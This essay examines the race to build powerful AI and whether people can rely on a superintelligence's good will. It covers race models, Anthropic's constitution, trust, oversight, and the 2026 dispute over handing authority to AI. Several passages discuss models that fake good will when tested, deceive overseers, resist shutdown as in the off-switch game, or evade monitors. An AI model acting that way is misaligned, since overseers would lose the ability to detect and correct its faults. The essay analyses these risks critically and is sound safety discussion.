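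A few companies currently decide whether to go ahead with powerful AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that they are still the ones deciding when they choose to be careful. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to go public.

### If others will build it anyway

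Developers often answer these objections by saying that someone less careful would build the system if they did not. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this situation in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and it avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams.

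Suppose two teams know each other's skills, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, its rival can win by choosing a level slightly below s − d.

1. By winning this way, the rival gets about s − d.
2. By letting the leader win, it gets s(1 − e).
3. It will therefore cut its own safety to win unless s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which means that s can be no more than d/e.

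The leader can stay ahead only if its safety is at or below d/e, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, this limit is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can stay ahead with complete safety. In the full model, having more teams can increase the risk of disaster. Better information about one another's skills can also increase it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to reduce its safety.

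The model explains why careful people may take risks that they all regret, but it doesn't show that a given company is right to race. Suppose again that controlled superintelligence is worth 100 and losing control is worth −1,000. A careful company has a 90% chance of control, so its system has an expected value of −10. A reckless rival has an 80% chance, so its system has an expected value of −120. If the rival is certain to build unless the careful company builds first, the expected result is better if the careful company goes ahead. If neither builds, the result is 0, which is better than both.

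The rival might not build, and racing makes the careful company less careful. Suppose the rush lowers its chance of control to 82%. Its system is then worth −98, and going ahead beats holding back only if the rival is more than 82% likely to build otherwise. Each company can also do this calculation with itself as the careful one, and they can't all be right. Zvi Mowshowitz presses this point against Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, the company also gets others to race.

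The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more zeal. Williams thought that weighing the results could not settle the matter, because taking the job would mean giving up the commitments George lives by. Even someone who cares only about results should check whether George will still slow the work down once he depends on the salary and wants to please his colleagues.

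"Others will build it anyway" justifies a company in going ahead only if three conditions hold: the others would build it about as soon if the company stopped, the company's participation makes the outcome safer even after counting the speed it adds, and the company has honestly tried to arrange for everyone to stop. If any of these is false, the claim explains why the company continues but doesn't justify it. The same is true of fear of losing customers or investors, since those losses fall on the company and not on humanity.

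The claim may also be overstated. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, criticises prominent figures in AI for treating the arrival of superintelligence as inevitable. Karpf also says nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. Developers who go ahead because they expect nobody else to hold back help make that expectation come true, like the passengers on James's train.

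### The calls to slow down

In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The race model shows why a company with a small lead might think this sensible, since pausing would lose it its place and leave the danger to someone else. But the pledge had given competitors a reason to expect restraint. Anthropic could have kept that benefit without giving up much by promising to stop whenever its main rivals did.

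In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a stronger group of agents might do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In the terms of the first example, he thinks waiting would both teach people something and make the systems safer.

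Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised to match it. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose to withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was running tests.

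Evaluators would help with one problem in the race model by letting each company see whether the others were keeping their promises, which would give it less reason to break its own. For this purpose, evaluators should report on safety and reveal as little as possible about how capable each company's models are.

Employees made their own appeal in the letter "Pacing the Frontier" (2026). Their support matters because a company can ignore critics more easily than it can replace its researchers. Investors, however, are pushing against restraint. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that the companies were calling for restraint while raising money to build more capable systems.

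The governments were less willing than the companies to slow down. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposed slowdown an attempt to hold back China and keep an American monopoly. China had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wanted the slowdown to come with tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips.

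Trump's refusal makes an international agreement harder, and it may also block an American one because, according to Amodei, some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. But refusing to impose a slowdown doesn't require companies to hurry. Alberto thinks that only Anthropic and OpenAI are at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, each company's claim that the other will build anyway is true only as long as the two fail to agree. Both companies' leaders have said publicly that they want to go slower.

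A company could also slow down alone for as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He also says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out when such a pause is enough. It has to start before the risk passes an agreed ceiling, last long enough to keep later risks below it, and finish before the lead runs out. In one scenario, the company has a 12-month lead but would need 35.5 months of research to keep the risk below the ceiling, even if it paused immediately. A company in that position has to get others to pause as well or give up the ceiling.

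### Boldness without confidence

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build and govern it. He is right that the odds aren't fixed, but that doesn't show how good they are when a company decides to go ahead, and it strengthens the case for waiting while people improve them.

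A person can think a gamble is worth taking without believing it is safe. A patient who chooses surgery with a 70% chance of survival may be making a good decision, but he would be foolish to plan as if he were certain to live. Bostrom's models describe this kind of gamble. On their assumptions, people alive today are often better off accepting a large risk than choosing the alternative, but the models don't imply that anyone will be able to control a superintelligence. The argument that opened this inquiry is only against going ahead confidently, so it is compatible with taking such a gamble.

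The difference affects what a developer does. If loss of control has a value of −1,000, waiting five years for the decisive test is better than building now unless the chance of control is already above about 99%. A company that believes the chance is 99.9% values building now at 98.9 and waiting at 90.3, so it sees the test as a waste of time. If the true chance is 90%, it has chosen an option worth −10 over one worth 81. A company that is bold without being confident would see the value of the test. It would also tell the public its estimate of the odds, keep every means of stopping, and build only if building still looked better than waiting.

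## Relying on a system's good will

A developer that keeps every means of stopping a system can survive misjudging it. Some people would give up those means because they expect a superintelligence to want what is good for people. If they are right, constraining it has little point and may even do harm by holding back a benevolent system. But the case for giving up those means depends on whether anyone can know that the system is benevolent.

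### Trust and reliance

Nobody can personally guard everything they care about. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of her stamp collection, which she sometimes has to leave in someone else's care. She thought that trusting that person means relying on his good will, and that only trust, not mere reliance, can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant took his walks so regularly that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were relying only on his habits.

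According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, people who monitor and constrain someone may rely on him but do not trust him. By this standard, a company that monitors its AI agents and cuts off their internet access does not trust them and doesn't have to. Anyone who gives up such constraints needs trust or a substitute for it.

It is unclear whether an AI system can have good will in the sense that a friend does. For safety, it would be enough if the system reliably did what is good for people even when nobody could stop it. Its reasons for behaving well matter because they determine what it does once oversight ends. Until then, a system that behaves well because people are watching may look exactly like one that behaves well because it cares about them.

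A trustworthy person has to be competent and willing to do what others trust him to do. A trustworthy superintelligence would therefore have to understand what is good for people, want it, and keep wanting it as its power grew. People judge each other's good will from years of acquaintance, a shared human nature and the knowledge that betrayal usually has consequences for the betrayer. None of this helps much with a new kind of machine that could betray people without facing any consequences.

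Baier also proposed a test for whether trust is morally sound. Roughly, the trust should survive each side learning what the other relies on. An employer's trust in a cashier fails this test if it depends on the cashier not knowing that the security camera is broken. A developer's trust in a model also fails if it depends on the model not knowing when it is being tested, since the arrangement may break down once the model finds out.

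Baier observed in a later article, quoted in ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, that only those with limited knowledge, and usually even less control, can trust. An all-knowing and all-powerful God could not trust anyone. People facing a superintelligence would be in the opposite position, with every occasion to trust it but very few ways to find out whether it deserved their trust.

### Choosing what a machine wants

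Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term "motivation selection" for methods of giving a machine suitable aims, and distinguishes four. Direct specification means writing down the rules or goals, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Domesticity means giving the machine modest aims, such as answering questions while affecting the world as little as possible. Indirect normativity means describing a way to work out the right aims and leaving the machine to do it, as in Yudkowsky's idea of carrying out what people would want if they knew more. Augmentation means starting with a mind whose motives are already good, perhaps a human one, and making it more intelligent.

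All four approaches still require people to get something right. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory specified his goal directly, and it ruined him. A domestic machine needs an exact definition of "as little as possible", and a machine given its goal indirectly has to interpret its instructions as its designers meant them. An augmented mind may lose its good motives as it changes.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton suggested building something like a mother's instinct into advanced AI. He thought that trying to keep such systems submissive would fail, because they would be much cleverer than people and would find ways around the controls. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He expected most systems with this instinct to keep it even if they could remove it, because they would not want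 people to die, which is the same reasoning as in the story of Gandhi and the button. Hinton said he didn't know how to build such an instinct technically.

Mothers' care for their babies shows that care can persist across a large gap in ability. But the baby did not create that care and cannot test for it. Evolution produced it over millions of years in which the children of uncaring mothers were more likely to die, and some mothers still neglect their children. Developers would have to do as well as evolution did, with far fewer attempts.

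A baby also controls very little. It can get food and comfort by crying, but its mother decides where it lives and when it goes to bed. Human mothers usually want their children to grow up and run their own lives, and Hinton's proposal would need to include that wish too. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with him the same week, saying she wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

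### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character it wants them to have and is used in training them. Anthropic mostly explains values instead of laying down rules, because it thinks narrow rules can teach a model the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person asking, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about people.

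Anthropic gives Claude a few absolute prohibitions. For now, it also wants Claude to treat not undermining human oversight as more important than its other ethical values. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. But it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, or try to escape monitoring or shutdown, even when resisting would be right. Anthropic accepts this drawback and hopes it is small.

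Its stated reason is that training is imperfect. A model might end up with bad values or mistaken beliefs without noticing it, so people need to be able to find and correct the fault. Anthropic doesn't want a model that is merely obedient either, because if such a model ever stopped obeying, it would have no other reason to treat people well. The reasoning is easier to see when the possible cases are side by side:

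| | The model accepts oversight | The model resists oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | People sometimes stop it by mistake and lose some benefit | Things may go well, but only by luck |
| Bad values | People can find the fault and correct it | Catastrophe is possible |

A developer that doesn't know which row it is in does better in the left column, because it gives up a little in the good case to avoid disaster in the bad one. In Baier's terms, Anthropic is trying to make a model trustworthy while not yet trusting it. Anthropic says it intends to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

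### Where the evidence would come from

It is hard to see how anyone would know when to trust a system's good will. Developers judge a model's values from its behaviour in tests, the reasoning it writes down and what little they can learn from its weights. The same evidence leaves them unsure whether they can control it. A model that recognises a test can fake good will as easily as willingness to be stopped.

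Good will is in one way even harder to establish than constraint. Engineers can test a sandbox by attacking it. To test good will directly, they would have to see what a system does when nobody can stop it, and they cannot safely create that situation with a powerful system. The nearest substitute is to make the system believe that nobody can stop it, which works only as long as people can deceive it. Someone who relies on good will because the evidence for constraint is missing therefore needs more evidence than constraint would have required.

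Anthropic's approach doesn't require either safeguard to be perfect, because good values may prevent harm where oversight fails, and oversight may catch bad values. How much this helps depends on whether they fail together:

P(both fail) = P(bad values) × P(oversight fails | bad values)

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of having bad values, and oversight misses dangerous behaviour 10% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.5%. But a system with bad values may try to deceive its overseers. If it succeeds half the time, the chance of both failures rises to 2.5%. If it is capable enough to succeed every time, the chance is 5%, and oversight provides no extra protection. Combining good values with oversight therefore protects people best while systems are still fairly weak.

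A model's good will and the oversight of it can also fail together without any hostile intent. Developers train models to accept oversight, so one mistake in training may damage both that willingness and the model's other values. In one case, Mythos 5 and the monitor that read its transcript both misidentified a real target as a simulated one, so neither the model's concern for people nor the monitor helped.

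A system with good values can still resist oversight. In the off-switch game, a machine that is sure it knows what is best for people has no reason to let them decide whether to switch it off. For this reason, Anthropic wants Claude to accept oversight regardless of what Claude itself judges to be right in a given case.

Developers can keep the safeguards more independent by using monitors trained differently from the model, software limits that don't rely on any model's judgment, and evidence from the weights that a model can't easily fake. All of this takes time, and a company in a hurry is likely to give less of it to both safeguards, values and oversight. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

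### Whether control can be wrong in itself

Everything so far assumes that controlling an AI would be good if people could manage it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned this in *A New Control Problem?* (2022). Complete control over another person, as in slavery, is a serious wrong. Nyholm argued that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, because the relationship represents something bad even if the robot feels nothing. He thought control would be easier to defend where people could regard the technology as part of themselves, since controlling it would then be a kind of self-control, which is a virtue.

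Daniel Vacek replied in *Two Remarks on the New AI Control Problem* (2023) that people need only considerable control over AI, not complete control. He also denied that control over another human being is always suspect. Considerable control may be unobjectionable or even desirable when one person is responsible for what another does, as parents are for young children.

Vacek's answer works well for ordinary supervision, but less well for a mind that might deserve moral consideration and that people can copy, retrain or delete. Employers and parents have no such powers, and the control in his examples is also limited in time or scope. Quarantine may be a better comparison for a potentially dangerous AI, because it protects others by restricting people who have done nothing wrong, and it is justified only while the danger lasts.

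If AI systems can have interests, Nyholm's argument is also a reason against building a system that people would have to quarantine permanently. It gives little reason to build such a system and release it, because the people it might harm have interests too.

### Accepting successors

Control matters much less to people who would be content for AI to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). In a later book he wrote that humans should give these descendants every advantage and bow out when humans can no longer contribute.

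Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable.

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

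Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced, and he encourages people to feel good about it. The last of the four steps in his argument is open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that intelligence is not the same as power. Even if all four steps are right, they show only what will happen, not that anyone should welcome it or bring it about sooner.

The comparison with children does not fully support the claim that succession by AI would be good. Parents are glad to be outlived partly because they expect their children to have lives worth living. Nobody knows whether AI systems experience anything, and machines that felt nothing would not have lives worth living. Also, although parents make way for their own children, they have no right to decide that other people's children should make way.

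The objection from self-determination is that even if the successors are conscious, wise and kind, we would still live under the rule of beings far beyond our understanding, and nothing obliges us to create them. The bioethicist Nick Agar used this argument in 2010 against radically enhanced humans. James Hughes (2026), one of the people Agar was criticising, still thinks it is weak against gradual, democratic enhancement of people, but in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* he finds it strong against completely alien machine minds.

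People can delegate decisions without losing self-determination. They leave verdicts to judges and interest rates to central banks, often because the experts decide better, but voters can still change the law or replace the officials. Handing power to a superintelligence that nobody could remove would mean surrendering that power rather than delegating it, however well the system governed.

Many who expect such a handover do not welcome it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who thinks a superintelligence will end up ruling people permanently. He told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but much better than everyone dying. He would be right if those were the only two possibilities. He dismissed the third, not building the superintelligence, by saying that people can no longer stop its development.

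### The dispute of November 2026

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked this resignation in a lecture at Harvard in October. In the published version, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he speaks only for himself. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, an article in the student publication The Harvard Salient, reports his complaint that many in the industry assume that in the best case AI will take over most economic and political decisions. Ball answered that people built civilisation and are entitled to go on running it. The article objects that he had no account of what makes human rule worth keeping. A defender of self-determination may not need one, since people have a claim to govern themselves even when they do it badly.

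On 25 November, Axios reported that executives at other companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that humans will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI rather than fight to keep it.

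Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his argument that autocrats have always promised better and faster decisions than democracy. He thinks people should refuse that bargain even if the promise is true, and that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

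Public evidence does not establish what Anthropic's employees believe, but it is clearer about the company's chief, Amodei, who denies wanting humans to surrender free will to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi finds this denial consistent with his other public statements. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* cites two earlier remarks that seem to conflict with it. In February he told The New York Times that people would want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, and late in 2024 he predicted that AI leaders would give orders to humans. The first remark may concern particular tasks, and the second was a prediction, not a recommendation.

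Amodei distinguishes between handing over government to AI, which he opposes, and automating tasks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports his examples of such tasks as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. Amodei has mixed views on these, since automation may save many lives but also destroy jobs. The distinction is sensible, because someone who hires a driver keeps the right to choose where to go.

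But Kulveit and colleagues warn that enough automated tasks can add up to a handover that nobody chose. Amodei acknowledges the most dangerous case, in which AI systems build their successors so autonomously that people can no longer control the pace. He says there may need to be limits on this but does not say where they should be. The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

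Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" earlier in the month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a handover. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also found it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people in every field. Wang rejected as lazy the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to make it safe. He thinks people could have more power in the future, but that this probably requires the whole industry to change course.

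Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him. The charge is partly fair, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more without supervision. It is less fair to Altman now that OpenAI has proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people, though no such limit exists yet.

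Critics outside the companies see little difference between the two sides. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such a technology at all, and that Amodei has already decided this for everyone else. This objection goes beyond the companies' dispute, and none of them has offered the public that choice.

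thezvi thinks that most AI companies reject a handover but have no workable plan for avoiding one. He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak to use monitoring, and AI systems that are aligned, to stay ahead of those that are not. It would require a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one or enforce it. thezvi knows of only one alternative to a handover that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI in the first place. He may be too pessimistic, since nobody has shown that every other plan must fail. But a company that builds a superintelligence without such a plan will be relying on the system's good will, whether or not its leaders approve of doing so.
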